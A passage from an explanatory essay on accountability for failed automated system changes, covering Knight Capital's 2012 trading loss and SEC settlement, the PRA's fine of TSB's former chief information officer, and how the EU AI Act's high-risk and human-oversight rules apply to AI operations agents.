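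According to the SEC's order, one server mattered so much because the new code reused a signal that had once switched on an old function. Knight had stopped using that function years earlier but had never deleted it. The signal started the new code on seven of the eight servers and the old function on the eighth. The old function should have stopped once it had filled a customer's order, but Knight had moved the code that counted the trades without retesting the function, so it kept sending orders.

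Knight's engineers tried to repair the router while the market was open. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. But incoming orders still carried the signal that triggered the old function, so it began to run on all eight servers instead of one.

Knight Capital's router made millions of unintended trades in about 45 minutes. The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reported that the losses exceeded $460 million and brought the firm close to bankruptcy. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that referred to the router and identified an error. The SEC accepts that Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, but says they gave the firm a chance to find the fault.

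Knight paid $12 million, less than 3% of what it lost in the market, to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings. The penalty was for breaking the market access rule, which requires firms that trade directly on the market to have controls that limit the risks. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a law firm's analysis, lists several failures, including the lack of controls to ensure that staff deployed new code properly and to keep leftover code from running. Knight also lacked procedures to guide employees' responses to significant incidents. The offence was therefore the missing safeguards, rather than the technician's mistake or the size of the loss.

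An operations agent could easily have made the same bad repair, since rolling back is a common fix for a fault that follows a release. Knight's rollback failed because engineers reversed the code without reversing the signal that went with it. A dry run limited to the servers might have shown nothing wrong. A control that stopped the router once its trades exceeded a set amount would have limited the loss no matter who made the change, and the SEC faulted Knight for lacking adequate controls of this kind.

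### The fine on TSB's former chief information officer

The SEC penalised only the firm. In April 2023, however, Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks, fined Carlos Abarca, who was TSB's chief information officer during its failed IT migration in 2018.

TSB had moved its customers' accounts to a new platform in April of that year. The data transferred successfully, but the platform had serious technical faults, and many of the bank's 5.2 million customers had trouble using their accounts. TSB did not return to normal until December. The platform's main supplier was SABIS, a company in the same banking group, which relied on many subcontractors.

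The PRA fined Abarca £81,620, after a 30% discount for settling. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that TSB managed and supervised its outsourcing properly. Before the move, he had relied on SABIS's assurance that it was ready, without making sure that TSB had adequately checked the basis for that assurance. The PRA did not fine him for making a faulty change himself, or simply because he was in charge when the bank's systems failed. TSB had separately paid £48.65 million in fines to the PRA and the Financial Conduct Authority for failings in operational risk management and governance, including in its handling of the outsourcing.

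Under British rules for senior managers, a manager in a designated role has to take reasonable steps to ensure that the part of the business they run meets regulatory requirements. This duty is similar to the internal test of accountability, which is based on what someone controlled, knew and could have prevented, but the manager also has a legal duty to find out what is happening in their area.

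An executive who lets an agent repair a bank's payment systems is in a comparable position. If she relies on the supplier's published success rate without testing the agent on the bank's own systems, and the agent then stops payments for a day, a regulator might reach a similar finding. If she has tested the agent, limited its permissions and arranged a way to stop it, she has a good defence even if the agent fails. The PRA's finding against Abarca concerned the steps he took beforehand, and a harmful outcome does not prove that such steps were unreasonable.

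### When the EU AI Act requires human oversight

These duties apply whether or not the software that made the change was an AI system. The EU AI Act is specific to AI, but its human oversight rules cover only systems that it classes as high-risk, so they do not require a person to supervise most operations agents.

Critical infrastructure is the category most likely to include an operations agent. It covers AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Critical digital infrastructure can include cloud services and data centres, so at first sight an agent that repairs a large cloud provider's servers might qualify.

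Most of these agents fall outside the category because they are not safety components. Under the Act's introductory text, safety components directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure or the health and safety of people and property. One example in the text is a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. An agent that restarts a failed checkout service or moves traffic between servers instead protects the availability of a service. An agent that controls emergency cooling in a data centre to prevent a fire is much more likely to qualify. Components intended solely for cybersecurity are not safety components, so an agent that only installs security patches would also fall outside the category.

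The Act's list of high-risk systems includes AI that assesses people's creditworthiness. An agent that repairs the server running such a system is not assessing anyone, so it does not become high-risk just because a bank uses it. An agent with permission to change the credit model's settings would be harder to classify, since its repairs could alter decisions about people.

Under the EU AI Act, the supplier of a high-risk agent must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system in a safe state. A pause that leaves servers out of service might not count as a safe state. The supplier must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias. The company using the agent must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These rules do not require someone to approve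 every action, and the degree of oversight depends on the risk, the agent's autonomy and the setting. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties, so they do not yet apply.

Whether an agent is high-risk depends largely on the purpose its supplier specifies. Under AWS's terms, its AI services, including DevOps Agent, are not intended for critical systems that may lead to serious injury, death, or environmental or property damage, which makes the agent less likely to be high-risk as sold. But a company that puts a general operations agent in charge of a data centre's emergency cooling may have changed the agent's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. The Act would then treat that company as the provider, and the company would have to meet the design requirements that normally fall on the supplier.
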